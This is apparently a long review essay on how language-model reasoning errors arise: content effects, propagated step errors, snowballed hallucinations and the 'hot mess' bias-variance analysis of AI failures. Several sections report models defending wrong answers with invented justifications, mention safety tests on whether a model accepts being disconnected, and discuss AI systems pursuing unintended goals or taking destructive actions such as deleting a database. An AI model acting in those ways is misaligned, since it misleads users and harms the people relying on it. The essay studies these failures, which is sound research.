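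Some of the large gap on "What did X do?" may come from the scoring. The implausible sentences contain many long actions, such as "blared the siren at", and models had to reproduce the wording exactly. The researchers describe correcting the automatic scores by hand only for the plausible half. About 1 percent of those scores were wrong, mostly on this type of question. If the implausible half had a similar error rate, scoring errors would explain at most about six of the 27.6 points.

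The reasoning traces show the failure more directly. One sentence states, in a very roundabout way, that a bicycle orbited an ambulance and that the ambulance cycled around a train. When asked what the bicycle did, Gemini answered "cycled around", reasoning in its trace that this phrase makes sense with a bicycle. Another sentence says that a teacher read a mailman his rights, but Gemini answered that nobody in the sentence did. DeepSeek's reasoning model identified the teacher after 3,498 tokens of repetitive reasoning, while Claude took 601 tokens.

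These are a few chosen traces, so they don't show how many of the errors arose this way. Because the swapping procedure leaves every noun's typical action elsewhere in the same sentence, one could count how often a wrong answer pairs a noun with its typical action. In a sentence with seven actions, a wrong answer chosen at random would do this one time in six. A much higher rate would be strong evidence that the models were guessing from plausibility, whereas the accuracy gap alone could partly reflect unusual words.

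On easy questions about the deepest sentences, reasoning shrank the accuracy gap between plausible and implausible sentences from 37.9 points to 2.7 for Claude, from 21.9 to 10.1 for Gemini, and only from 25.5 to 20.7 for DeepSeek. On medium questions, Claude had a gap only with reasoning, scoring 84.1 percent on plausible sentences and 71.0 percent on implausible ones. The counting question may explain this. Given a sentence in which a lawyer "prepared his case", all the reasoning models counted the case as an entity and answered four, while the answer key has three. The implausible sentences contain many things that could be counted this way, including mail, medicine and sirens. If this is the cause, some of the errors are reasonable answers to a vague question.

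The study also tested 24 volunteers on eight sentences with up to four nested clauses. Their accuracy on plausible sentences went from 83 percent to 67, 39 and then 72 as the nesting deepened. Plausibility helped them only some of the time. Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that people process these sentences differently from models. But each of those percentages comes from three people reading one sentence, so an unusually easy or hard sentence could produce the same pattern.

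### An answer can fit the world and contradict the text

Gemini's answer about the bicycle makes sense as a statement about bicycles, but it is wrong because it doesn't match what the sentence says. The kiwi answer has almost the opposite fault, since it uses every detail in the text but ignores the common knowledge that a small kiwi is still a kiwi. Both errors are sensible in a way, but they need different remedies. Training a model to rely more on common sense might fix errors like the kiwi one and make errors like the bicycle one more frequent.

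Errors of the first kind are also harder for a reader to notice. Suppose a lease requires five months' notice and a model says the tenant must give one month's. One month is a common notice period, so a reader would have to check the lease to catch the error.

Well-known results show the same pull towards believable conclusions in logic problems. In a syllogism, two premises lead to a conclusion, and the argument is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. The premises "all students read" and "some people who read also write essays" do not imply that some students write essays, because the essay writers might all be other people. Many people still call the argument valid, but they are much less likely to accept an argument of the same form when it concludes that some students are professors. Psychologists call this a content effect.

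In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) found that every language model they tested on syllogisms, including GPT-3.5 and several versions of Google's PaLM 2, was more accurate when logic and belief agreed. This was mainly because the models accepted believable conclusions whether or not those conclusions followed from the premises. When the conclusion was unbelievable, most of the models' answers depended more on the logic.

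The effect depended on the task. When the models completed sentences like "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...", they were nearly always right, and believability made no reliable difference. In a harder task, they had to choose which two of four cards to turn over to check a rule, and most did better when the rule was realistic than when it was arbitrary. In the nested sentences, too, plausibility hardly mattered until the grammar became difficult. Models may fall back on world knowledge when working from the text gets too hard.

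Accepting the argument about essays is a borderline case of an input-respecting error. We can identify the question the model seems to have answered, which is whether the conclusion is true, but it could have answered that without reading the premises. To test this, one could delete the premises. If the model still answers "valid", they probably played little part in its original answer.

Researchers were still treating content effects as an open problem in 2025 and 2026. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites work showing that models prefer plausible conclusions in multiple-choice syllogisms, and that the bias extends to other forms of logical inference. SemEval, a yearly set of contests for language-processing systems, made it the subject of a 2026 task. As *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes, the contest used 960 syllogisms, divided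 evenly between valid and invalid arguments and between believable and unbelievable ones. The score penalizes a system for its content effect (CE):

Score = Accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE))

A system with 95 percent accuracy scores 95 if it has no content effect, but only 34 if its content effect is 5 on the contest's scale.

The main evidence against a general reliance on plausibility comes from Rabern and colleagues, who set their logic problems in both English and Lewis Carroll's nonsense vocabulary. Averaged over ten models, accuracy at picking valid conclusions was 83.0 percent in English and 84.4 percent in nonsense. Accuracy at translating into logical notation was 70.7 percent in English and 69.2 percent in nonsense, and no difference in any condition exceeded 6.7 points. If models generally substituted knowledge of the world for logic, the nonsense vocabulary should have lowered their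 accuracy.

This result can be reconciled with content effects. A program generated the English sentences, which describe things like a human chasing a donkey, and knowledge of the world seldom favors one conclusion over another. The comparison shows that these models don't need familiar words to reason, but it doesn't test what they do when familiar words suggest the wrong answer. A third version of each argument, in ordinary English with a valid but plainly false conclusion, could test that.

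## Does a wrong answer follow from the model's own earlier steps?

An answer can contradict the question and still follow from the model's own earlier steps. To check whether it does, researchers often treat the written solution as a graph. Each step is a point, with arrows leading to it from the earlier results it uses. They can then check separately whether a step's result is true and whether it follows from those earlier results.

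### How one slip spreads

Here is a longer version of the pens problem. A shop has 7 boxes of 8 pens and receives 5 more boxes. It sells 30 pens, divides the rest equally between two shelves, and charges 3 dollars a pen. How much are the pens on one shelf worth? Suppose a model gets one multiplication wrong:

| Step | What the model writes | Correct value | Is the result true? | Does it follow from earlier steps? |
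|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 + 5 = 12 boxes | 12 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 12 × 8 = 86 pens | 96 | No | No |
| 3 | 86 − 30 = 56 pens left | 66 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 56 ÷ 2 = 28 pens per shelf | 33 | No | Yes |
| 5 | 28 × 3 = 84 dollars | 99 | No | Yes |

Only one step in five of this solution is true, but four in five are valid given the steps before them. A study that counts true steps will therefore rate the solution much lower than one that counts valid steps.

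Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) named these kinds of mistakes in *Faith and Fate*. A local error has correct inputs but a wrong result, like step 2. A propagation error applies a valid operation to a wrong input, like steps 3 to 5. A restoration error reaches the correct result from a wrong input, as if the last line were 28 × 3 = 99. They count this as an error because the working doesn't support the result. Their definitions don't cover a step that starts from a wrong input and also gets the operation wrong, such as 28 × 3 = 74.

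They looked for these errors in GPT-4, prompted with a few worked examples, and in a version of GPT-3 they had trained on written-out solutions. The tasks were long multiplication, a logic puzzle about who lives in which house, and choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum without choosing two that are next to each other. Each task has a known procedure, so a program could compute the correct value at every step.

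Dziri and colleagues found that almost all early steps were fully correct, but the proportion fell sharply toward zero as the chains of dependent steps got longer. Propagation errors were usually more common than local ones. They plot the rates at each depth but don't give overall totals.

They conclude that the models can do single steps but can't plan and combine them. The excess of propagation errors is weak evidence for this, because long chains would produce it even if the model planned perfectly. If a model makes one slip in a five-step chain, and the slip is equally likely at any step, it will spoil two later steps on average, so propagation errors will outnumber local ones two to one. The excess is better evidence that the models often continued validly from a wrong value, since a step with a new mistake of its own would not count as a propagation error.

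Dziri and colleagues also work out how quickly slips should ruin a long calculation. Let ε be the chance that a step spoils a correct intermediate result, and let c be the highest chance that a step turns a wrong result back into a correct one. If sₙ is the chance of being correct after n steps, then:

sₙ ≤ (1 − ε)sₙ₋₁ + c(1 − sₙ₋₁)

As the chain gets longer, this upper limit approaches c / (c + ε). If ε is 2 percent and c is 0.1 percent, the model has at most a 38 percent chance of being correct after 50 steps, and the limit eventually falls to about 5 percent. If the model rechecked its work well enough to raise c to 20 percent, the limit would fall only to about 91 percent. The argument is therefore more worrying for the models of 2023, which rarely rechecked their work, than for reasoning models that do.

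Restoration errors were common in the puzzle and the list task. When the model multiplied four-digit numbers by two-digit numbers, a size absent from its training, 82.3 percent of its correct final answers came after at least one error in the working. Dziri and colleagues think the model may have memorized many products without memorizing the intermediate steps. Correct answers with faulty working also occur in harder mathematics. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025), a survey of methods for judging written reasoning, cites a test in which up to 51.8 percent of correct answers to olympiad-level problems had invalid reasoning.

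These cases limit what we can conclude from step-consistency. The arrows in the graph show which earlier results a step ought to use, but the model may have produced the step in some other way. Dziri and colleagues acknowledge this, since they had no access to the models' internal activations. In the example above, the 84 in the last line follows from the 28, but that alone doesn't prove the model used the 28 to get it.

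### Checking a step against its premises

Multiplication has a standard procedure, so researchers know in advance which steps depend on which. Ordinary written solutions don't mark these dependencies. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) had language models add them. For each step, the model lists its premises, which are the smallest set of earlier statements needed to verify it. The original question counts as an earlier statement.

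The checking then has three stages. A model first checks the step's arithmetic in isolation, then judges whether the step follows logically from its premises. Finally, a program marks every valid step in the graph that relies on a faulty one. Mukherjee and colleagues call these "accumulation errors", which are essentially the earlier study's propagation errors.

They tried this on solutions to maths problems by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. Their collection has 203 solutions with correct answers, 214 with wrong answers, and 190 originally correct solutions into which GPT-4o inserted a mistake. OpenAI's o1-preview labeled 764 steps as having an error of their own and 741 as valid but based on an earlier error, so 49 percent of the faulty steps followed from earlier ones.

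This is the clearest overall figure in these studies, but part of it is artificial. When GPT-4o added a mistake, it also had to adjust the later steps to fit, which deliberately created inherited errors. Two of the researchers also checked 71 samples and found problems with the error labels in five.

The totals also suggest that the example with the pens is a little too simple. If nearly all of the 764 flawed steps came from the 404 solutions with natural or added mistakes, those solutions had almost two flawed steps each, so many of them must contain a second mistake. Solutions had 7.3 steps on average, and the longest path of dependent steps had a depth of about 6. Most steps therefore lay on a single chain, so a mistake near the start could easily affect the final answer.

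Language models have trouble spotting inherited errors. The table gives the percentage of steps that two models labeled correctly in wrong solutions to GSM8K problems. In the "premises only" rows, the model picked out the premises itself.

| Model and what it saw | Correct steps | Steps with their own error | Steps that inherit an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, all earlier steps | 97% | 61% | 12% |
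| Llama 3.1 70B, premises only | 89% | 75% | 58% |
| GPT-4o, all earlier steps | 96% | 48% | 13% |
| GPT-4o, premises only | 94% | 55% | 45% |

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the improvement to removing irrelevant text, which made the models less likely to label every step correct. That probably explains the better results on steps with their own error, but the much larger gain on inherited errors likely has another cause. When the model saw all the earlier steps, it had to identify valid steps that rested on false ones. In the new method, a program labels those steps automatically once the model has flagged the earlier error. Some of the gain therefore comes from the program rather than from better judgment by the model, though it is still useful to anyone building a checker.

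Restricting the context makes weaker models less accurate on correct solutions. Llama 3.1 8B correctly labeled 92 percent of the steps in correct GSM8K solutions when given the full context, but only 65 percent when given just the premises it had chosen. A model that misses a necessary premise will label a valid step as unsupported. GPT-4o did not have this problem on GSM8K, but its accuracy on correct solutions to harder competition problems fell from 99 to 92 percent.

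Deliberately added mistakes were also easier to identify than natural ones. Using premises, GPT-4o correctly labeled 87 percent of steps in the GSM8K solutions with added mistakes and 65 percent in the naturally wrong ones. Tests on added mistakes may therefore overstate how well these checkers, including those that look for the first wrong step, would perform on a model's real mistakes.

### Does reinforcement learning make the steps more consistent?

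Reinforcement learning often rewards a model only for its final answer. A program can easily check that answer, but nobody checks the steps, which receive the same reward whether or not they are sound. In principle, this could teach a model to reason more carefully, or just to reach correct answers more often, even through unsound steps.

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, trained a very small model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, in this way on GSM8K problems. They used GPT-4o to check its solutions before and after training for false premises, false rules, arithmetic errors, and badly formatted answers. They call a solution "coherent" if it has none of these faults.

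On problems that the model solved only after training, about 85 percent of the solutions were coherent after training, compared with 0 percent before. Samineni and colleagues count a solution as coherent only when its final answer is correct, so the original model automatically scored zero on these problems, regardless of how coherent its reasoning was. The problems that the model solved both before and after training allow a more informative comparison. On these, coherence improved with training and reached as much as 96 percent.

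The judge, GPT-4o, is another weakness. It chose the right label for only 57.8 percent of 200 solutions that people had labeled. Half of those solutions had no errors, so a judge that approved every solution would have scored 50 percent. Samineni and colleagues note that GPT-4o often missed formatting errors, which accounts for some of the shortfall.

Samineni and colleagues conclude that the training improves local coherence but doesn't necessarily lead to correct solutions. The warning is sensible, but their measurements can't support the claim, because no solution with a wrong answer can count as coherent under their definition. That definition also differs from step-consistency. The solution that starts with 12 × 8 = 86 and continues validly would fail their test because of its arithmetic error. Testing whether training makes wrong answers more step-consistent would require scoring those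 answers too and separating inherited errors from new ones.

*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compares versions of the same small model trained with rewards for the final answer, the steps, or both. It cites earlier work in which rewarding only the answer often produced unreliable reasoning, while supervising the steps substantially reduced errors in them. So even if rewarding only the answer helps on average, it may not be the best way to get sound reasoning.

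### Defending a wrong answer

So far, each wrong step has led to the next, but a model can also give its answer first and then invent reasons for it. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) studied this in the 2023 versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The models were given 1,500 yes-or-no questions, which asked whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, or whether a series of flights connected two cities.

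The models nearly always began with "yes" or "no" and explained afterwards. When asked whether 10,733 is prime, GPT-4 answered no and explained that it equals 3 × 3,577. But 10,733 is prime, and 3 × 3,577 is 10,731. When asked in a new conversation whether 10,733 is divisible by 3, GPT-4 correctly answered no. It also named John P. Hale as a senator who had attended the University of Pennsylvania, but when asked about him separately, it said he went to Bowdoin College.

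Zhang and colleagues call such a claim a snowballed hallucination, a false statement that supports an earlier mistake and that the model rejects when asked about it alone. When asked separately, ChatGPT rejected 67 percent of the false claims in its explanations and GPT-4 rejected 87 percent, so missing knowledge alone does not explain these claims. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models support an answer they have already written because they are trained to produce text consistent with what came before.

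But every claim in the second round was false, so the correct answer was always some form of "no". A model that tended to reject claims in short questions would score well without recognizing any particular mistake. Asking about true factors, real flights and correctly matched senators in the same way would show how much of the 67 and 87 percent came from this tendency.

A snowballed claim fits the model's earlier statements in the same reply but conflicts with what the model answers in a separate conversation. For example, "It equals 3 × 3,577" would, if true, justify the earlier statement that the number is not prime. A check that only compares the sentences within a reply could miss the error.

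Asking the models to think step by step removed many errors. They answered every senator question correctly and got at most 10 percent of the prime-number questions and 30 percent of the flight questions wrong. The remaining errors still snowballed. In one reply, ChatGPT wrote that three flights left a city when there were only two, and then used the nonexistent flight in its route. For GPT-4, about 95 percent of the remaining wrong answers contained a snowballed claim. Raising the temperature to 0.6 or 0.9 made little difference to the error rate or the snowballing.

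Reasoning models are less likely to commit to an answer in their first word, but they can still settle on a wrong one early in the chain of thought and then reason in support of it. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) gives an example from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The model first wrote that something happened "maybe in 2005" and later that it was "fairly sure" of the date, which was wrong. In other cases from the study, a model made up details that supported its initial guess.

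*TuringSpace* (2026) reports similar behavior on interactive CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs. Models often misread the screen initially and then invented evidence for that reading, especially when they had also worked out a correct alternative. These findings resemble snowballing, but invented evidence alone doesn't show that a model has better information available. Zhang and colleagues' result is unusual because they used a separate question to compare the claim a model made in defense of its answer with the model's judgment of the same claim on its own.

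### When the answer contradicts the working

Models sometimes reach one conclusion in their reasoning and then give a different answer. Mensa, Zane and colleagues (2025) found this in *Easy to Complete, Hard to Choose*, which tested models on 100 Italian proverbs. Each question in their test, ProverbIT, gives the beginning of a proverb and four wrong endings, so the correct choice is always the fifth option, "none of the other answers". In the paper's English example, "Actions speak...", the wrong endings include "at higher volume compared to speech" and "quieter than words".

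One study examined 300 replies each from Qwen 3 and DeepSeek R1, two reasoning models that show their full chains of thought. Qwen gave 113 wrong answers, and in 14 of them (12 percent) the final choice contradicted the conclusion of its reasoning. The same happened in 6 of DeepSeek's 87 wrong answers (7 percent). The reasoning had reached the correct answer in all 14 of Qwen's cases and in 5 of DeepSeek's 6.

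Mensa and colleagues report contradictions between the reasoning and the final answer only among wrong answers. If a model's reasoning chose a wrong ending but its final answer was "none of the other answers", the reply would count as correct and would not appear in these figures. We would need to know how often that happened before deciding whether the reasoning is more reliable than the final answer.

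Most of the wrong answers did not contradict the reasoning. One of Qwen's mistakes is an especially clear example. The Italian version of "out of sight, out of mind" is "far from the eyes, far from the heart". Qwen wrongly gave the ending as "close to the heart" and then chose the option with exactly those words, so its answer followed from its earlier mistake.

The same kind of contradiction occurs in answers to factual questions. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) describes a model that was asked who founded the jazz group the Red Hot Peppers. In its reasoning, the model settled with some doubt on Freddie Keppard, but it then answered Fred Hager. The study calls this a "think-answer mismatch". Nothing in the reasoning explains the name in the answer, whereas a propagated error has an identifiable cause earlier in the text.

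### Claims made in separate answers

Snowballing shows that a model can contradict itself between conversations. Testing this more generally requires claims that have to fit together, and probabilities are useful because exact rules connect them. Suppose a news source reports that a factory will close, and the source may be either careful or careless. The overall chance of closure has to be an average of its chance in each case, weighted by how likely each case is. This is the law of total probability:

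P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X | z)

Here X is the event, z is a possible state of the hidden fact, and P(X | z) is the chance of X if that state is true.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether seven current models follow this rule. In one of his problems, the correct chance that a source is careful is 25.8 percent. The factory has an 11.4 percent chance of closing if the source is careful and a 37.4 percent chance if it is careless. Its overall chance of closing is therefore 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or 30.7 percent. He asked for each probability in a separate conversation so that a model could not adjust one answer to fit another.

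He then compared the model's direct answer with the value D implied by its other answers:

r = logit P(X) − logit D

The logit of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which gives more weight to differences near 0 and 1. A perfectly coherent model would have a gap r of zero. If a model's other answers implied 30.7 percent but it answered 40 percent directly, the gap would be about 0.41. Near 50 percent, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

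A gap may appear because the model has inconsistent judgments or because its answers vary with the wording. To separate these, Potash asked some of the questions in three ways, such as "How likely is it that..." and "Estimate the probability that...". For each problem i and wording k, he treats the gap as a stable part plus noise:

rᵢₖ = μᵢ + eᵢₖ

The variance of the three gaps for a problem estimates the variance of the noise, σ². Averaging three wordings removes most of the noise but leaves σ²/3, so he subtracts that from the average squared gap:

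persistent incoherence = √(mean of r̄ᵢ² − σ²/3)

Here, r̄ᵢ is a problem's average gap over the three wordings, and a negative value under the root counts as zero. A model whose gaps scatter around zero scores close to zero, however noisy it is. The noise estimate probably includes ordinary randomness between samples as well as the effect of wording, because he asked each version only once.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent incoherence (95% interval) | Rewording noise | Average error against the truth |
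|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 0.64 | 0.50 |

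The two most coherent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, had average gaps of less than 2 percentage points. Gemini and GLM had the same average gap for different reasons. Much of GLM's seems to come from unstable answers, so averaging several replies should reduce it. Gemini's gaps persisted when the wording changed, and averaging would not remove them. The intervals are wide because the persistent part is estimated from only 83 comparisons for each model. Opus's estimated persistent gap of zero doesn't show that it is more coherent than GPT, whose small persistent gap was easier to detect because its answers were less noisy.

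All the models were nearly coherent when a problem stated every number and had a single hidden fact. They were less coherent when the problem used phrases such as "most sources are careful" and asked about a claim made of several linked parts. On those problems, the average gap was 0.16 for GPT, 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. Longer reasoning didn't seem to help. GPT and Opus used about 400 and 500 reasoning tokens per answer, while DeepSeek used about 16,900. A model's answers were also no more coherent when a different wording of the same question led it to reason for longer.

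A model can also be coherent and wrong. GPT's average error was about four times the average gap between its direct answers and the answers implied by its other judgments, so both were often wrong in the same direction. Some of this error comes from turning words into numbers. If a model takes "usually" to mean 90 percent when the hidden figure is 75 percent, its answers can agree with each other because they share the same mistake.

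Larger gaps went with larger errors in every model. This is partly guaranteed, since two different answers to the same question can't both be correct. The gap doesn't show which answer to trust. When the two answers differed by more than 0.5, the one implied by the model's other judgments was closer to the truth 64 percent of the time for Gemini but only 28 percent of the time for Haiku.

In one of its errors, DeepSeek gave an answer that contradicted its own correct judgments. The problem described 300 batteries from two production lines, some charged slowly and some quickly, and asked how likely a battery would be to keep most of its capacity if it were charged slowly. DeepSeek correctly worked out the share of batteries from each line and how well each line's batteries did with slow charging, which together imply a probability of 60.5 percent. Its direct answer was 67.35 percent, which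 would have been correct if the question had asked for the success rate among the batteries that had actually been charged slowly. Most of those came from the line whose batteries lasted better.

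## Does a model repeat the same mistake when asked again?

A wrong answer can follow from a model's earlier steps and still appear only once. Researchers test whether a model repeats a mistake by asking the same question many times and comparing the answers. Hägele and colleagues did this in *The Hot Mess of AI*, partly out of concern for safety. They wanted to know whether advanced AI systems would fail by consistently pursuing goals that nobody intended or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. Repeated attempts should produce much the same failure if the system has a wrong goal, and varied failures if it is a hot mess.

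### Splitting error into bias and variance

A kitchen scale might read 20 grams too high every time, or it might be right on average but give a different reading each time. In statistics, bias is the consistent part of an error, and variance is the part that changes from one measurement to the next. A model's errors can be divided the same way.

Take a question with four options, of which A is correct. We can write each reply as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for each of the others. The target is (1, 0, 0, 0), and a reply of "B" is (0, 1, 0, 0). Averaging many replies gives the share that went to each option. The error is the average squared distance between a reply and the target, and it splits exactly into two parts:

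error = bias² + variance

Here, bias² is the squared distance from the average reply to the target, and variance is the average squared distance from the individual replies to the average reply. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / error

Suppose a model is right 40 percent of the time and picks each of three wrong options 20 percent of the time. Its average reply is (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), so bias² is 0.6² + 3 × 0.2², or 0.48. The squared distance from the average reply is 0.48 for a correct reply and 0.88 for a wrong one, so the variance is 0.4 × 0.48 + 0.6 × 0.88, or 0.72. The error is the sum of bias² and variance, 1.2, and the error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, 0.6.

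The table compares this model with three others. The last column isn't part of the calculation.

| How the model answers | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence | Chance that two wrong answers match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the same wrong option | 2 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Never right, picks the three wrong options equally often | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 33% |
| Right 40% of the time, picks each wrong option 20% of the time | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.6 | 33% |
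| Right 90% of the time, otherwise picks the same wrong option | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 | 100% |

The model in the bottom row makes the same mistake every time it is wrong, yet it has the highest error-incoherence. The model in the second row spreads its mistakes as evenly as possible and scores only 0.33. A high score therefore doesn't mean that a model's errors differ from one another. Variance also includes the difference between wrong and right answers, so a model that is usually right and occasionally wrong will always score high.

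If a model only ever gives one wrong answer to a question, and gives it with probability q, its error-incoherence is 1 − q. If a developer then improves the model so that it gives this answer 10 percent of the time instead of 90 percent, its error-incoherence rises from 0.1 to 0.9, although the mistake hasn't changed.

The paper's main results use a different measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which works with the logarithms of probabilities and summarizes the replies with a geometric average. It can give much higher scores when each reply is a single letter. Such a reply counts as giving the other letters a probability of zero, which has no finite logarithm, so Hägele's group replaced the zeros with about one in a trillion. The geometric average puts nearly all its weight on the most common answer. When that answer is correct, almost all the error counts as variance, so the model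 that is right 40 percent of the time scores above 0.99 instead of 0.6.

For the leading models, the researchers reduced this problem by asking them for a probability for each option instead of a letter. They also repeated the analysis with squared error and found similar trends.

### Longer reasoning

Hägele and colleagues ran their experiments in the summer of 2025, mainly on Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The tests included GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 5,700 questions from MMLU, a broad exam. They also included SWE-bench Verified, in which models try to fix 500 real software problems, and safety questions, such as whether a model would accept being disconnected.

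Each question received at least 30 answers. On the two exams, three answers came from each of ten prompts, and each prompt put a different random set of worked examples before the question. An answer could therefore change because the examples changed rather than by chance, so this is a looser test of repeatability than sending an identical prompt 30 times.

The data for the software tasks show only which automatic tests each attempt passed. If a test passes in a fraction p of the attempts, its bias² is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence is p. This score can't show whether the failed attempts contained the same bug.

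Across all the tasks and models, error-incoherence was higher when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The researchers call this their most robust finding. But harder questions need more reasoning, so difficulty could explain the result. One LessWrong commenter called the result trivial, arguing that everyone makes more mistakes on harder tasks.

More mistakes can also mean a lower share of variance, as the 1 − q formula shows for a single question with one tempting wrong answer. The overall effect depends on how the errors are spread over the questions. For example, if a model gets nearly every easy question right, much of its remaining error may come from a few questions with faulty answer keys. Its correct answers to those questions are marked wrong every time, which makes its errors on easy questions look systematic.

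To control for difficulty, the paper splits each question's answers at the median length and compares the longer half with the shorter half. Accuracy is about the same in both halves, but error-incoherence is much higher in the longer one. Because both halves contain answers to the same questions, question difficulty can't explain the gap.

Another objection is that the correlation between length and variation may come from the questions rather than the models. For some questions, a short argument may support only one answer, while a long argument can make several look plausible. Longer answers would then vary more, whoever was answering. The control can't rule this out, but it does show that a long attempt is a useful warning sign, even if the length doesn't cause the variation.

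It also doesn't show whether the wrong answers in the longer half differ from each other. Suppose that in its short attempts, a model always gets one question right and always gets another wrong. In its long attempts, it gets each question right half the time and gives the same wrong answer to that question the other half. Accuracy is 50 percent in both cases, but error-incoherence rises from 0 to 0.5.

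When the researchers deliberately gave models larger reasoning budgets, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. This suggests that an unusually long attempt may be a symptom of a model's uncertainty rather than its cause. The researchers think larger budgets may help models backtrack and correct their errors. They looked for signs of this by counting how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait" in its reasoning, but the results were unclear. The count had little relation to error-incoherence on GPQA, and on MMLU error-incoherence was higher when "Wait" was more frequent.

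### Larger models

The researchers compared Qwen3 models of different sizes on exam questions grouped by difficulty, which they estimated roughly by how long the 32-billion-parameter model reasoned about each question. Larger models had less bias and less variance. On easy questions, variance fell faster than bias as model size increased, so the remaining errors became less incoherent. On the hardest questions, bias fell faster, and the errors became more incoherent.

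The LessWrong critique that objected to the word "coherent" also argues that the paper's emphasis is selective, since error-incoherence stayed flat or fell as models got larger in most of the experiments. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for example, it fell in four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly in the hardest. The critique argues that the upward trends in Qwen3 are probably noise.

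Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an Anthropic researcher who worked on the paper, replied that the conclusion depends on how one weighs the experiments. In his view, two of the three settings the paper highlights show a robust increase with intelligence, and only the results for language models on exams are mixed.

One of those two settings is a small survey he published in 2023. Five people ranked 60 entities, including animals, well-known humans, companies and machine-learning models, by intelligence. Six others ranked them by coherence, meaning how well an entity's behavior fits a single, consistent set of goals. Entities ranked as smarter tended to be ranked as less coherent. But an opinion that Google is less single-minded than a simple animal is no evidence about whether a language model repeats its wrong answers, so the survey is weak support for a claim about error-incoherence. The other setting,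 which involves very small models, has a similar limitation.

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the study's raw data in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*. They report that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend, and that error-incoherence sometimes contradicts ordinary intuitions about consistency. Some disagreement between measures is expected, because when a model gives the right answer more often, its answers agree more often but its error-incoherence can still rise. Tan and colleagues found that errors repeated in every sample persist or even increase as models grow, which also counts against the idea that mistakes simply become more scattered.

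Hägele and colleagues revised the paper and its blog post after this criticism. They now use the term "error-incoherence", although the paper still often shortens it to "incoherence". The post explains that the measure describes the makeup of the errors, not their number, and calls the measure's relationship with intelligence "inconsistent". Sohl-Dickstein conceded that they had written the post too hastily and that parts were sloppy. The abstract's emphasis remains much the same. It says that the effect of model size depends on the experiment, then singles out the settings where larger models were more incoherent.

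### A model that imitates an optimizer

The other setting that Sohl-Dickstein cited tests whether a model learns the right goal before it learns to reach it reliably. The researchers took a mathematical function shaped like a stretched bowl in four dimensions and used a simple program to generate thousands of paths toward its lowest point. They trained small networks similar to language models, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to predict each step as a string of digits. Each network then had to generate its own 2,048-step path toward the lowest point from each of 4,096 starting points.

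Error-incoherence rose as the networks took more steps. Bias and variance both fell as the networks got larger, but bias fell much faster. The researchers conclude that larger networks learn the correct objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over a long sequence.

According to the critique, the small networks erred because they lacked the ability to follow the path, not because they were pursuing a wrong goal, so their bias is little evidence of what a capable system with a bad goal would do. Sohl-Dickstein answered that the trends researchers measure in simple systems often continue in much larger ones, and that he trusts them more than thought experiments. That may be reasonable for quantities such as a model's overall prediction error, which researchers have tracked across many model sizes. The share of error due to variance has a much shorter record, and in the exam results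 the direction of its trend changed with the difficulty of the questions.

This experiment also didn't involve asking again. The networks always chose the most probable digit, so a second run from the same starting point should have produced the same digits. The variation came from the different starting points.

### Averaging many answers

If much of a model's error is variance, averaging several answers should reduce it. The researchers tested this with o4-mini on GPQA, collecting 320 answers per question and averaging them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size while bias stayed the same, as the theory predicts. For the model in the table that is right 40 percent of the time, averaging ten answers would cut variance from 0.72 to 0.072 and leave bias² at 0.48, so its error-incoherence would fall from 0.6 to 0.13.

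A vote would usually choose the correct option for this model, because 40 percent is more than any wrong option gets, while averaging would still give 60 percent of the weight to wrong options. But if the wrong answers were all the same, that answer would win the vote 60 to 40.

Neither method is much use for actions that can't be undone, such as deleting a company's database, because the model can't average the results of repeated attempts as it can with 32 answers to an exam question.

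### Are varied failures less dangerous?

Hägele and colleagues take their results as some evidence that future AI failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained into the system. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They still worry about systems pursuing badly chosen goals that people trained into them.

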